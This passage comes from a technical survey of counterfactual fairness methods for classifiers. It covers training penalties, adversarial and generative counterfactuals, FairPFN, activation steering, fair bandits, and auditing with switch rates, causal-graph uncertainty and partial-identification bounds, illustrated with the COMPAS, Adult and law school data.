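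## Training with penalties, adversaries and counterfactual data

A designer can also push a classifier towards fairness during training by adding a penalty to its loss that grows with the difference between a person's actual and counterfactual predictions. This works with any model that learns by gradient descent. Unlike averaging predictions, it requires counterfactual records only for training.

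### Why the penalty cannot count label flips

Let sᵢ be person i's actual score and sᵢ′ the score for the counterfactual record. Most methods in this section minimise a loss of the form

(1/n) Σᵢ [−yᵢ log sᵢ − (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − sᵢ)] + λ · (1/n) Σᵢ d(sᵢ, sᵢ′).

The first term measures prediction error, d measures unfairness, and λ sets how heavily unfairness is penalized. If d is simply 1 when the label flips and 0 when it does not, the penalty equals the flip rate, which gradient descent cannot directly minimize. Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to how a tiny change in that weight affects the loss. Such a change moves the scores slightly but almost never carries one across the threshold, so the flip rate stays the same and its gradient is zero.

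Researchers therefore penalise differences in scores or log-odds. These substitutes can rank unfairness very differently from the flip rate:

| Scores in the two worlds | Label flips at 0.5 | Difference in scores | Excess of that difference over 0.05 | Difference in log-odds | Squared difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48 and 0.52 | yes | 0.04 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| 0.90 and 0.99 | no | 0.09 | 0.04 | 2.40 | 5.75 |

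The person whose label flips gets the smaller penalty on every measure. With squared log-odds, the other person's penalty is more than 200 times as large, so training focuses mostly on someone whose label was never close to flipping.

The difference in scores, |s − s′|, is the probability that a threshold drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 falls between s and s′, giving them different labels. Its average is therefore the flip rate averaged over all thresholds. Penalising |s − s′| controls that average, but the flip rate at the threshold in use can still be high. Penalising the difference in log-odds also limits the difference in scores, which is at most a quarter as large.

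A designer could target one threshold by replacing the step with a steep S-shaped curve and penalising the difference between the curve's values at s and s′, though none of the methods below does this. This amounts to training for a random threshold concentrated around the intended one. A steeper curve brings the penalty closer to the flip rate, but fewer people then contribute a useful gradient.

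### Fairness under several causal models at once

Experts may disagree about the causal model that generates the counterfactual records. *When Worlds Collide* (Russell, Kusner and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a university predicting which students will graduate on time. Race may affect whether a student needs a job, and having a job reduces hours of study. Some experts might add a direct effect of race on study, or of the job on graduation, and each version implies different counterfactuals.

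Requiring exact fairness under every version can leave a classifier with no information it can use. In the test example, suppose one expert puts the disadvantage of group 1 at 8 points and another at 5. An exactly fair classifier must then give a result of x in group 0 the same score as both x − 8 and x − 5 in group 1. Results three points apart in group 1 must therefore get equal scores. If a higher result never lowers the score, the classifier has to ignore the test.

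Russell and colleagues therefore relax the definition. Writing φ(x, a) for the score, they require for every record that

P(|φ(X(A←a), a) − φ(X(A←a′), a′)| ≤ ε | X = x, A = a) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here ε is the tolerated difference in scores, and δ is the share of a person's possible counterfactuals for which the difference may exceed ε. If the record determines the counterfactual, δ is zero. Setting both to zero gives the strict version that Kusner and colleagues set aside.

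Counting violations of this condition would again produce a step function, so the penalty for each causal model is

max(0, |φ(x, a) − φ(x′, a′)| − ε),

averaged over sampled values of U and summed over the models. Russell and colleagues describe it as the tightest convex substitute for the count. When the model's output is linear in its weights, the whole training problem is convex and an optimiser can find the best solution. This covers the log-odds of a logistic regression but not its probabilities. The designer trains with several values of λ and keeps the smallest one that satisfies the condition.

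The paper calls both of its tests classification, but the law school test predicts a grade and reports root mean squared error. The other test is a classification task on the COMPAS data, with race as the sensitive attribute and two causal models that differ in some of their arrows. The condition had to hold for at least 95 per cent of people under both models. At small δ, a logistic regression and a neural network were clearly more accurate than a constant prediction, and they approached the accuracy of an unconstrained classifier as ε grew. The logistic regression became as accurate as the network at δ = 0.5 and ε of about 0.13. Those tolerances are generous, because half of a person's possible counterfactual scores may differ by any amount, and a difference of 0.13 is enough to flip many labels.

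The method also requires a list of candidate models, and it offers no protection if the true model is missing from the list. A follow-up, *Counterfactually Fair Prediction Using Multiple Causal Models* (2018), contrasts the ε-relaxation with its own aim, which is to make fully counterfactually fair predictions from a given set of models. The example with 8 and 5 points suggests that such predictions may be able to use very little information.

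### Pairing log-odds in text classification

For text, designers often create counterfactuals by swapping words. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, studied classifiers that flag toxic comments on internet forums. Their baseline classifier gave "Some people are gay" a 98 per cent probability of being toxic and "Some people are straight" 2 per cent, because words such as "gay" are common in the toxic comments it was trained on.

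They compared three remedies. Blindness replaces every identity term with the same placeholder. Augmentation adds copies of the training comments with swapped terms and unchanged labels, much as Zhou and colleagues later did with counterfactual records. Logit pairing, named after another word for log-odds, adds the penalty

λ Σᵢ |zᵢ − zᵢ′|,

where zᵢ and zᵢ′ are the log-odds for the original comment and for a randomly swapped version.

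The classifiers were neural networks, trained on about 160,000 labelled Wikipedia comments. The fairness gap is the average difference in scores between a comment and its swapped versions. Garg and colleagues measured it on short, non-toxic comments from another forum, separately for 35 identity terms used in training and for terms held out of it:

| Method | Gap, training terms | Gap, held-out terms | "Some people are gay" | "Some people are straight" |
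|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.140 | 0.091 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Blindness | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.087 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.076 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Augmentation achieved little, probably because it never directly compares the two versions of a comment. Blindness closed the gap completely for the training terms, but at a threshold of 0.5 it flags both example sentences as toxic. A penalty on differences likewise doesn't determine what score the two versions should share; only the accuracy part of the loss can do that. Fairness towards the training terms barely carried over to the held-out terms.

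Overall accuracy hardly changed. The probability that a classifier scores a random toxic comment above a random harmless one stayed between 0.962 and 0.964 for every method. But among comments with identity terms, the classifier trained with logit pairing missed 83 toxic comments that the baseline had caught, and caught only 20 that the baseline had missed. In 27 of the 83, swapping the identity term changed the meaning. "That's so gay" is an insult in a way that "That's so straight" is not, and requiring equal scores there can harm the group under attack. Garg and colleagues tried applying the penalty only to non-toxic comments, but the network still learned to treat the identity terms alike in all comments.

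Swapping one word also tests something narrower than counterfactual fairness, because it changes a group's name but not the other details that go with membership. For example, "Christians go to church" becomes "Jews go to church".

### Removing A from an inferred U with an adversary

For tables of personal data, later work generated whole counterfactual records. Grari, Lamprier and Detyniecki (2020), in *Adversarial Learning for Counterfactual Fairness*, address the leakage described earlier, in which an inferred U still reveals the group. They train three neural networks together. An encoder infers U from a record, a decoder reconstructs X and Y from U and A, and an adversary predicts A from U. The encoder and decoder minimise

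reconstruction error + λ_adv · log p(a | u),

plus a term that keeps U close to a standard normal distribution. Here p(a | u) is the probability that the adversary gives to the person's true group. The adversary is trained to raise this probability and the encoder to lower it, until U ideally contains nothing about A.

The decoder then produces counterfactual records by combining a person's U with another value of A. A separate classifier minimizes the usual loss plus the squared difference in its log-odds between the two versions of each record. The encoder can use the outcome Y because the finished classifier doesn't need U.

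Grari and colleagues measured leakage by the largest correlation that any function of U has with any function of A, which is zero only under independence. In the table, the leakage figures are for an encoder that receives X and Y. Unfairness is the average squared difference in log-odds:

| Data and sensitive attribute | Leakage, without → with adversary | Accuracy, without → with penalty | Unfairness, without → with penalty |
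|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 0.61 → 0.18 | 84.2% → 83.7% | 0.0114 → 0.0002 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.38 → 0.17 | 67.1% → 66.7% | 0.0118 → 0.0001 |
| Bank, age from 30 to 60 or not | 0.50 → 0.25 | 90.6% → 90.6% | 0.0376 → 0.0000 |
| Synthetic insurance, age | 0.64 → 0.45 | 99.5% → 93.2% | 0.1426 → 0.0001 |

The adversary reduced leakage but did not remove it. The unfairness figures come from the method's own counterfactuals, so they mainly show that the classifier learned to satisfy its penalty. On the Adult data, even the value of 0.0114 without the penalty implies that scores changed by less than 0.03 on average. Zuo and colleagues found a total effect of 0.229 for their unconstrained classifier, using the same data and sensitive attribute. A gap that large suggests the two studies generated very different counterfactuals.

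The synthetic data provide a stronger test because their true counterfactuals are known. Measured with these, unfairness fell from 0.184 to 0.0014, which corresponds to an average change in scores of less than 0.01. When the encoder was trained without an adversary, the same penalty reduced true unfairness only from 0.181 to 0.133, so the quality of the generated records mattered more than the penalty. Grari and colleagues report no flip rates and prove nothing about labels.

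### Which counterfactuals should the penalty use?

Ma, Melnychuk and colleagues (2023), in *Consistent End-to-End Estimation for Counterfactual Fairness*, object that the U in such methods is not identifiable, so the generated records may be wrong however well the networks fit the data. Their method uses a generator network to turn a record directly into its counterfactual, without inferring U. A discriminator network is trained to tell which of the two versions is real, and the generator is trained until the discriminator can no longer do so.

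They prove that this recovers the counterfactuals under strong conditions. Group membership may affect only one feature, which must be continuous and strictly increasing or strictly decreasing in its noise. Even then, two answers remain possible: people keep their rank in the other group, or their ranks are reversed. Ma and colleagues therefore train several generators and penalise the classifier for the worst one:

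cross-entropy + λ · max over generators of E[(h(x) − h(x′))²],

where h is the classifier's output.

The guarantee covers differences in output, not labels, and it can be restrictive. In the test example, the classifier does not receive the group, so exact fairness would require equal scores for results of 66 and 74, then for 58 and 66, and so on. As with the two experts, no rule that favours higher results could satisfy this. Adding the group as an input would help if ranks are preserved, but the worst-case penalty also covers reversed ranks, so students 4 points above and 4 points below their group's mean would need the same score. With several affected features, the classifier may be able to combine them so that the group's effect cancels out. The conditions also exclude discrete features, such as a pass mark.

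*Learning Counterfactually Fair Models via Improved Generation with Neural Causal Models* (Kher et al., 2025) uses a generator that does not have to be invertible. Each structural equation is a neural network, and another network samples values of U that fit a record. One training term requires the counterfactuals of the whole population to reproduce the distribution observed in the other group. Many models meet this requirement, so an optional term favours counterfactuals close to the actual record. Adding this term is a choice about the joint distribution, like choosing a cost in optimal transport.

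They also criticise squared-error penalties for comparing only averages, and propose a penalty that is zero only when the actual and counterfactual predictions have the same distribution. The difference can matter for classifiers. If a record always scores 0.6 and its counterfactual scores 0.2 or 1.0 with equal probability, the averages agree, but at a threshold of 0.5 the acceptance rates are 100 and 50 per cent. However, the criticism does not apply to every squared penalty. Grari and colleagues compare predictions pair by pair for the same U, so their penalty is zero only if every pair agrees, which is a stricter condition than equal distributions.

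Kher and colleagues tested the new penalty on synthetic insurance data and on crime statistics for American communities. In both tests, it balanced error and fairness better than the penalty used by Grari and colleagues. The tests used only continuous variables, and the method would need a different way of comparing distributions to handle discrete data.

### FairPFN: learning fairness from synthetic causal models

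A designer who has no causal model can turn to a classifier that other people have already trained on millions of artificial ones. Robertson, Hollmann and colleagues (2025), in *FairPFN*, generate each artificial data set as follows:

1. Draw a random neural network to serve as a structural causal model, with a binary A that has no causes.
2. Run it to produce features and a yes-or-no outcome that A may affect.
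3. Run it again with all of A's outgoing arrows removed, to produce a "fair" outcome.

A transformer learns to predict the fair outcome from the biased data by minimising cross-entropy. After training on about 1.5 million causal models, it can make predictions for a new data set without further training. The user supplies the data and says which column is A.

On 40 per cent of 600 synthetic data sets for binary classification, no competing method was both fairer and more accurate than FairPFN, although some competitors used the true causal model. The effect of A on the average score was mostly between −0.2 and 0.2, with the largest errors on data sets of fewer than 250 people. On the law school and Adult data, this average effect was below 0.01, and accuracy was close to that of an unconstrained classifier. But positive and negative changes cancel in an average. Individual scores changed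 by up to 0.05 on the law school data and up to 0.2 on the Adult data, under causal graphs the researchers assumed.

Robertson and colleagues also tested CLAIRE on the Adult data. CLAIRE is an earlier method that trains fair representations with generated counterfactuals, and it did little better than a method designed for group fairness. The simple average of actual and counterfactual predictions did well throughout, and on real data FairPFN's predictions differed from that average by a mean of only 0.02.

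FairPFN still faces the problem that data cannot identify counterfactuals. In effect, it averages over all the causal models that fit the data, weighted by how often its training produced models of that kind. Russell and colleagues had rejected such averaging because the result may be unfair under every model. A prediction can also be unfair even when the outcome it predicts is fair. In the pass-mark example under monotonicity, the actual outcome is the fair one because graduation depends only on U, yet, as shown earlier, even the best prediction from the record flips 20 per cent of decisions at a threshold of 0.5.

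FairPFN assumes that the protected attribute A has no causes of its own, and it behaves like an ordinary classifier when this assumption is false. It also removes the effect of only one attribute. On the law school data, its predictions became more strongly correlated with sex when it removed the effect of race.

### Steering a trained transformer

Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026), in *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, change a network's activations, the internal numbers it computes for each input, without changing its weights. They ran TabPFN, the general-purpose tabular transformer on which FairPFN is modelled, with actual and counterfactual records and took the difference between the activations at one layer. They then added a multiple of that difference to that layer's activations whenever the model made predictions.

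The tests used COMPAS and UTICalc, a data set for predicting urinary tract infections in young children from seven yes-or-no features. Race was the sensitive attribute in both. One set of counterfactuals switched race and left all other features unchanged. For the other set, a language model rewrote the features that it judged race to affect. The changes at the chosen steering strength were:

| Source of the steering vector | UTICalc: total effect | UTICalc: accuracy | COMPAS: total effect | COMPAS: accuracy |
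|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTICalc, race switched | −0.154 | −0.055 | −0.089 | −0.043 |
| COMPAS, race switched | −0.125 | −0.010 | +0.165 | −0.025 |
| UTICalc, language model | −0.021 | 0 | −0.018 | −0.020 |
| COMPAS, language model | −0.088 | 0 | −0.046 | −0.006 |

The total effect fell in seven of eight cases. Anderson and colleagues suspect that in the eighth, the features left unchanged were too closely related to race. The larger reductions from counterfactuals that switch race are not evidence of greater fairness, because these counterfactuals, like averaging over the group label alone, ignore the effect of race on the other features.

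The language-model counterfactuals are hard to check. Anderson and colleagues discarded those that contradicted a causal graph estimated from the data, about a third for UTICalc and a quarter for COMPAS. But the estimation method assumes linear relations with no hidden common causes, which is doubtful for yes-or-no features. Steering with the vector from UTICalc's own language-model counterfactuals reduced the total effect on UTICalc but changed no predicted labels.

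It is also unclear whether steering removes information about race. The chosen layer accounted for only 1.6 per cent of the total effect, and most of the reduction was in the part of the effect that bypasses this layer. Adding the same vector to the actual and the counterfactual run does not change the difference between their activations there, so the scores can move closer together only through later non-linear steps. Those steps may make the model respond less to all its inputs, not just to race. The accuracy losses in several cases are consistent with this.

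### Learning from yes-or-no rewards

All the methods so far train on a fixed data set, but some classifiers learn from the results of their own decisions. Suppose that an agency assigns each jobseeker to one of K courses and observes only whether that person completes the assigned course. Learning problems of this kind are called bandits. Huh, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Minimax Optimal Regret for Causal Logistic Bandits with Counterfactual Fairness*, replace the numerical reward of a linear model with a yes-or-no reward. Its probability r(x, k) follows a logistic regression with unknown weights. A course k is fair for a person with features x if

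|r(x, k) − r(x′, k)| ≤ τ.

The agency knows the counterfactual features x′ but never observes a counterfactual reward. The constraint limits how much the person's chance of completing the course would change if their group were different, but it allows the agency to choose a different course for them in that case.

Huh and colleagues count two losses over T rounds: the reward lost compared with always choosing the best fair course, and the amount by which choices exceed the tolerance τ. They first prove that some problems cannot be learned. In their example, two possible worlds produce identical observed rewards but differ in one counterfactual reward, so the best fair course differs too. Whatever the agency does, its expected combined loss is at least T/8 in one of the worlds.

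Learning becomes possible if the observed features, pooled across all courses, vary in every direction that the weights can affect. The agency can then assign courses at random for m rounds, which adds at most m to each type of loss, and rely on its estimates afterwards. The estimation error shrinks in proportion to 1/√m but affects up to T rounds. Choosing m to balance these two sources of loss makes the total proportional to T^(2/3), so eight times as many rounds lead to four times the loss. Huh and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this rate in the worst case, except by logarithmic factors.

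The upper bound, m + 1024T√(V/m), has large constants. Here V reflects how hard the rewards and counterfactual effects are to estimate. If V = 1, the best choice of m gives 192·T^(2/3), which exceeds the trivial limit of T when there are fewer than about seven million rounds. The simulations ran for 10,000 rounds, with much narrower confidence intervals than the theory requires. The new algorithms exceeded the fairness tolerance by less in total than earlier methods did in these simulations, but the proof does not cover those settings.

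## Auditing a classifier: flip rates, bounds and group-level tests

Grari et al. and Chen et al. each measured unfairness on counterfactual records that their own method had generated. An independent auditor needs measures that suit decisions, counterfactual records that the audited method did not generate, and a way to report what the data cannot determine.

### Measuring changes in scores and labels

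An auditor runs the classifier on each person's actual and counterfactual records and computes the total effect on the score and the flip rate. Neither measure separates people who would gain from people who would lose. Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, therefore compute two switch rates:

- The positive switch rate is the share of rejected people whom the classifier would accept in the other group.
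- The negative switch rate is the share of accepted people whom it would reject in the other group.

The flip rate is the average of the two, weighted by the shares of rejected and accepted people. The following table gives the actual and counterfactual scores of ten people under two invented classifiers:

| Person | Group | Classifier 1 | Flips at 0.5 | Classifier 2 | Flips at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
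| 1 | 0 | 0.55 → 0.45 | yes | 0.70 → 0.55 | no |
| 2 | 0 | 0.72 → 0.62 | no | 0.80 → 0.65 | no |
| 3 | 0 | 0.80 → 0.70 | no | 0.85 → 0.80 | no |
| 4 | 0 | 0.90 → 0.80 | no | 0.95 → 0.90 | no |
| 5 | 0 | 0.30 → 0.20 | no | 0.35 → 0.25 | no |
| 6 | 1 | 0.42 → 0.52 | yes | 0.20 → 0.35 | no |
| 7 | 1 | 0.45 → 0.55 | yes | 0.25 → 0.40 | no |
| 8 | 1 | 0.48 → 0.58 | yes | 0.30 → 0.35 | no |
| 9 | 1 | 0.75 → 0.85 | no | 0.80 → 0.85 | no |
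| 10 | 1 | 0.20 → 0.30 | no | 0.10 → 0.20 | no |

Both classifiers accept the same five people and have a total effect of 0.10, but classifier 1 has a flip rate of 40 per cent and the other has a flip rate of zero. Classifier 1 has a positive switch rate of 60 per cent and a negative switch rate of 20 per cent. It disadvantages group 1, because all three people who would gain belong to that group and the one who would lose belongs to group 0.

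These results hold only for a threshold of 0.5. At 0.6, classifier 1 would flip nobody's label and classifier 2 would flip person 1's. An auditor who expects the threshold to change should compute the flip rate at several thresholds and also report the total effect.

### Simulated and semi-synthetic tests

True counterfactuals exist only in simulated data, where the designer draws U for each artificial person, runs the equations once for each group, and keeps both records.

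Semi-synthetic tests combine simulation with real data. Zhou and colleagues used artificial people modelled on real ones. Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, instead kept the real Adult records and invented the sensitive attribute. They assigned each person to one of two groups by a coin toss, then set the recorded race to "Other" with probability 0.8 in one group. They know the effect of this attribute because they created it.

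If a classifier treats simulated people unfairly even though its designer used the correct causal model, the method has failed. A designer can also generate the data with one causal model and build the classifier with another, to see how much a wrong assumption matters. But good results do not show that real people would respond as the simulated ones do, because causal models that fit the same data can imply different flip rates.

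### Auditing over many causal graphs

To compute counterfactuals for real people, an auditor needs a causal graph, and with ten variables there are about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ to choose from. Valério and colleagues use the data to narrow the choice:

1. The auditor rules out some arrows in advance, such as any arrow into race.
2. A causal discovery algorithm searches for graphs that explain the statistical dependencies in the data. It runs on many random resamples, usually 100.
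3. Where the data do not determine an arrow's direction, the auditor keeps every permitted version of the graph.
4. The auditor fits a linear causal model to each graph and computes the switch rates under each model.

The result is a mean and a 95 per cent interval across graphs. Valério and colleagues also measure how much the graphs disagree by averaging entropy over all arrows. If a share p of the graphs contains a given arrow, its entropy is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). The average is 0 if the graphs agree completely and 1 if every arrow appears in exactly half of them.

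They first tried the method on simulated data with a binary A and two continuous features. The results for a logistic regression depended heavily on the restrictions:

| Restriction | Mean positive switch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.205 | 0 to 0.600 |
| A comes before both features | 0.579 | 0.500 to 0.667 |
| No arrow from A to the first feature | 0.004 | 0 to 0.067 |
| No arrow from A to the second feature | 0.184 | 0 to 0.592 |

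The simulation sets A by a coin toss, so the restriction in the second row is correct. The near-zero rate in the third row is therefore almost certainly wrong, even though its interval is the narrowest. A narrow interval means only that the permitted graphs give similar rates.

For the COMPAS data, Valério and colleagues trained three classifiers to predict reoffending without using race. They required race, age and sex to come before all other variables. Of the white defendants who received a favourable prediction (no reoffending) from a random forest, 42 per cent would have received an unfavourable one had they been Black. The rate was 29 per cent for gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, and 27 per cent for logistic regression. Between 28 and 39 per cent of Black defendants with an unfavourable prediction would have received a favourable one had they been white.

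The interval for gradient boosting ran from 28.8 to 28.8 per cent. This precision is misleading because the interval covers only uncertainty about the graph, and every model in the audit has linear equations with additive noise and no hidden common causes. These models also fit discrete features poorly. For example, if a charge is coded as 0 for a misdemeanour and 1 for a felony, they can give it a counterfactual value of 0.7.

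On the Adult data, the audit found clear unfairness towards women only after the researchers fixed the causal order. Without that restriction, the results suggested no discrimination but were highly uncertain.

### Bounds for a given graph

Even with the right graph, counterfactuals of discrete features are often not identifiable, because the data do not show how one person's results in the two groups are related. Wu, Zhang and Wu (2019), in *Counterfactual Fairness: Unidentification, Bound and Algorithm*, therefore compute bounds. They consider people in the disadvantaged group, here group 1, who share a profile Z = z, meaning the values of some chosen features. The effect for this profile is

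P(Ŷ(A←0) = 1 | A = 1, Z = z) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Z = z).

The second term is the observed acceptance rate. Assuming no hidden common causes, Wu, Zhang and Wu prove that the first term is unidentifiable exactly when the profile contains a feature that A affects and that in turn affects the prediction. The first term may be identifiable for a profile of age and native country, but usually isn't if the profile includes occupation. Counterfactual fairness conditions on the whole record, so the problem arises for any classifier that uses a feature affected by A.

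To obtain bounds, they let the affected features in the profile take whatever values would be best or worst for the person. If m stands for these features and w for the rest of a complete record, the counterfactual acceptance probability lies between

minₘ P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, m, w) and maxₘ P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, m, w).

In the pass-mark example with Ŷ = X, a student who failed in group 1 might have passed or failed in group 0, so the bounds on the probability of passing in group 0 are 0 and 1. These bounds are calculated without the pass rates, which imply that the probability is at least 1/3.

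Wu, Zhang and Wu tested the bounds on simulated binary data whose true effects they could calculate. The intervals for the four profiles were 0.23 to 0.29 wide, and all contained the true effect. With a tolerance of 0.05, the auditor could establish unfairness for three profiles but could not reach a decision on the fourth.

### Building a classifier from the bounds

The same paper uses the bounds to repair a classifier. The repaired classifier is randomised. For each combination of features, group and original label, it gives a positive final label with a set probability. The method chooses these probabilities to minimise the error rate while keeping both bounds within a tolerance τ for every profile. Since the error rate and the constraints are linear in the probabilities, standard linear programming software can find them.

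The following results are for logistic regression with τ = 0.05. The effects are the largest true ones across the four profiles in the simulated data:

| Method | Largest effect, simulated data | Accuracy, simulated data | Accuracy, Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 1.000 | 60.4% | 77.2% |
| Only features that A does not affect | 0 | 56.6% | 66.9% |
| Residuals, assuming additive noise | 1.000 | 59.7% | 73.9% |
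| Repair with bounds | 0.049 | 62.5% | 69.5% |

The residual method fails because binary variables do not follow an additive model. In the simulated data, the repaired classifier is more accurate than the original, probably because it can treat each combination of features separately while a logistic regression is nearly linear. On the Adult data, the repair lowers accuracy by almost 8 percentage points, and the repaired classifier is only 2.5 points more accurate than one that ignores all affected features. This version of the dataset has 65,123 records instead of the usual 48,842, so the accuracies are not comparable with those in earlier sections.

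The pass-mark example shows why the guarantee is so restrictive. The bounds require the acceptance probabilities for a pass and for a fail in group 0 to both be within τ of both those in group 1. With τ = 0.05, passing the test can raise a student's chance of admission by at most 10 percentage points. The classifier has to be nearly fair under every joint distribution of the two results, including ones few people would consider plausible.

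### Tighter bounds from response patterns

Later in 2019, the same three researchers and Hanghang Tong found the tightest possible bounds for discrete data in *PC-Fairness* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019). *PC-Fairness* uses an idea from Balke and Pearl. Background factors, however complicated, can produce only the four response patterns in the earlier table of students, from passing in either group to failing in either. The auditor can therefore replace the unknown background factors with the share of people who follow each pattern.

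The observed frequencies and the effect for a given profile are both linear functions of these shares, so a linear programme can find the smallest and largest effects consistent with the data. For the failed student in group 1, the interval for the probability that they would have passed in group 0 shrinks from 0–1 to 1/3–1. For a student in group 1 who passed, it remains 0–1.

Wu and colleagues compared both methods on simulated data without hidden common causes:

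| Profile | True effect | Earlier bounds | Tight bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.344 | 0.088 to 0.505 | 0.088 to 0.505 |
| 2 | −0.056 | −0.438 to −0.021 | −0.078 to −0.021 |
| 3 | 0.232 | −0.119 to 0.298 | 0.128 to 0.285 |
| 4 | 0.080 | −0.210 to 0.207 | 0.011 to 0.150 |

The earlier intervals are all 0.42 wide, while three of the new ones are between 0.06 and 0.16 wide. On the Adult data, the average width for eight profiles fell from 0.27 to 0.13. At a tolerance of 0.1, the tight bounds are enough to determine whether the outcome is fair for five of these profiles, compared with four using the earlier bounds.

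The method can also bound the effect along selected causal paths, which is useful when a designer considers some effects of group membership acceptable. Its main limitation is that the number of patterns grows very quickly with the number of causes. A binary feature has four patterns with one binary cause, 256 with three and about 4.3 billion with five. Wu and colleagues point out that only the variables responsible for the ambiguity need these patterns.

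These effects are differences in acceptance rates among people with the same profile, so opposite changes can cancel. If the profile is the whole record, a deterministic classifier gives everyone with that profile the same actual label. Any label changes then go in the same direction, so the effect's absolute value is the flip rate for that record.

### When a hidden factor affects both group and features

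The results so far assume that group membership and the features share no hidden causes. Suppose a neighbourhood's history influences both who lives there and how well its schools teach. Then we can't infer from the pass rates of 60 and 40 per cent what would happen if a student changed group. Every student might get the same result in either group, with the whole gap coming from the neighbourhood. The flip rate of Ŷ = X could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, whereas without hidden confounding it had to be at least 20 per cent.

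Wu and colleagues found the same loss of information in a simulation with a hidden common cause. The four intervals for the effect along two of the causal paths were all exactly 1.0 wide, for example from −0.455 to 0.545, while the true effects were between −0.09 and 0.15. Since the actual acceptance rate is known, an interval this wide means the counterfactual rate could be anything between 0 and 1.

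An auditor can get narrower intervals by assuming a limit on the strength of the hidden confounding. *Causal Fairness Under Unobserved Confounding* (Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel, 2023) sets this limit with a parameter Γ. Γ = 1 means there is no hidden confounding. At Γ = 2, if half of a set of otherwise comparable people belong to a group, each value of the hidden factor can be at most a third more or less common in that group than in the whole set. Larger values of Γ give wider intervals. An auditor with no basis for choosing Γ can raise it until the conclusion changes and report that value.

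Schröder and colleagues apply this to three effects, not to counterfactual fairness itself. The direct effect of A bypasses the other features, the indirect effect passes through them, and the spurious effect comes from common causes of A and the outcome. They note that Kilbertus and colleagues analysed counterfactual fairness in 2019, but allowed hidden confounding only between features and assumed additive noise.

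### A Bayesian method and two verdicts on COMPAS

In *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim allow hidden common causes and sample from the causal models that fit the data. They prove that a hidden variable with finitely many states can represent any such model. For four binary variables that share hidden causes, 17 states are enough.

In each round, the algorithm draws a hidden state for each person, then new structural functions and new probabilities for the states, so that the model continues to reproduce the data. After 2,000 warm-up rounds, it records the fairness measure in each of the next 4,000. The interval covers the middle 95 per cent of these values.

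This interval can be much narrower than the range of possible values, because it leaves out models that the algorithm rarely draws. How often it draws a model depends partly on the prior distribution the researchers choose. A larger sample doesn't remove this influence, since the data do not distinguish between the models. Rho and colleagues suggest that auditors who want to approximate the worst case use the smallest and largest sampled values.

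Rho and colleagues applied the method to the COMPAS risk score itself, counting a score above 5 out of 10 as high. Black defendants were 25 percentage points more likely than others to receive a high score. The causal graph, which combined the output of a discovery algorithm with the researchers' own restrictions, contained no path from race to the score. The counterfactual effect of race was therefore exactly zero, and they conclude that the score is counterfactually fair with respect to race. The spurious effect, which was between 0.235 and 0.277, accounted for the whole gap.

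Valério and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion for classifiers trained on the same data set. They audited different predictions, but the two groups probably disagree mainly because they assumed different causal graphs. Valério and colleagues assumed that no hidden factor influences both race and criminal record, so any association between the two counted as an effect of race. Rho and colleagues allowed hidden factors and attributed the association to them. Their zero effect therefore comes from the graph, not from measuring how scores would change. They still consider the spurious effect unfair, since an algorithm could infer something like a defendant's postcode and use it against Black defendants.

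For age and sex, the graph did not settle the answer, and the intervals were wide:

| Person and change | Prior offences | Charge | Change in the probability of a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 → over 30 | more than 2 | misdemeanour | 0.03 to 0.37 |
| Under 30 → over 30 | more than 2 | felony | 0.01 to 0.25 |
| Woman → man | at most 2 | misdemeanour | 0.08 to 0.47 |
| Woman → man | at most 2 | felony | −0.06 to 0.31 |
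| Woman → man | more than 2 | misdemeanour | −0.36 to 0.07 |
| Woman → man | more than 2 | felony | −0.41 to −0.02 |

For young defendants with at most two prior offences, the sampling did not converge. The results for women suggest that the direction of the effect depends on their record. An average over all women could therefore be close to zero even if many individual scores would change.

### What acceptance rates reveal without a causal graph

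Bounds and graph-based audits take considerable work, while comparing acceptance rates requires only decisions and group labels. If group membership is unconfounded, these rates already limit the flip rate of a deterministic classifier. Let p₀ and p₁ be the acceptance rates in groups 0 and 1. They are then also the shares of the whole population that the classifier would accept if everyone belonged to group 0 or to group 1. The flip rate is smallest if the larger set of accepted people contains the smaller one, and largest if the two sets overlap as little as possible:

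|p₀ − p₁| ≤ flip rate ≤ min(p₀ + p₁, 2 − p₀ − p₁).

For acceptance rates of 60 and 40 per cent, this gives the range of 20 to 100 per cent from the pass-mark example. If a selective school accepts 10 per cent of group 0 and 5 per cent of group 1, the flip rate is between 5 and 15 per cent. But at least half of the students accepted in group 0 would be rejected if they were in group 1, which is a reason to report the negative switch rate separately.

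When group membership is unconfounded, unequal acceptance rates prove unfairness because the lower bound on the flip rate is then above zero. A classifier with equal acceptance rates can still be unfair. If it accepts 50 per cent of each group, the flip rate could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent.

### The dispute over demographic parity

Rosenblatt and Witter go further and argue that the two criteria are basically equivalent. Their proof that counterfactual fairness implies parity has two steps. Averaging the fairness condition over all records in group a gives

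P(Ŷ(A←a) = y | A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′) = y | A = a).

Since U has the same distribution in both groups, the right-hand side equals the actual rate in group a′, so the two groups have the same rate. Rosenblatt and Witter recommend checking parity as a simple test, because a predictor that violates it cannot be counterfactually fair.

In the law school data, the predictor based on residuals fails this test (p ≈ 6 × 10⁻¹⁵), while the one based on inferred knowledge passes. Silva objects that such a failure shows that the causal model behind the residuals is wrong and is not evidence against the definition of counterfactual fairness. An auditor still needs to know about the failure, because a classifier built on a wrong causal model may treat people unfairly.

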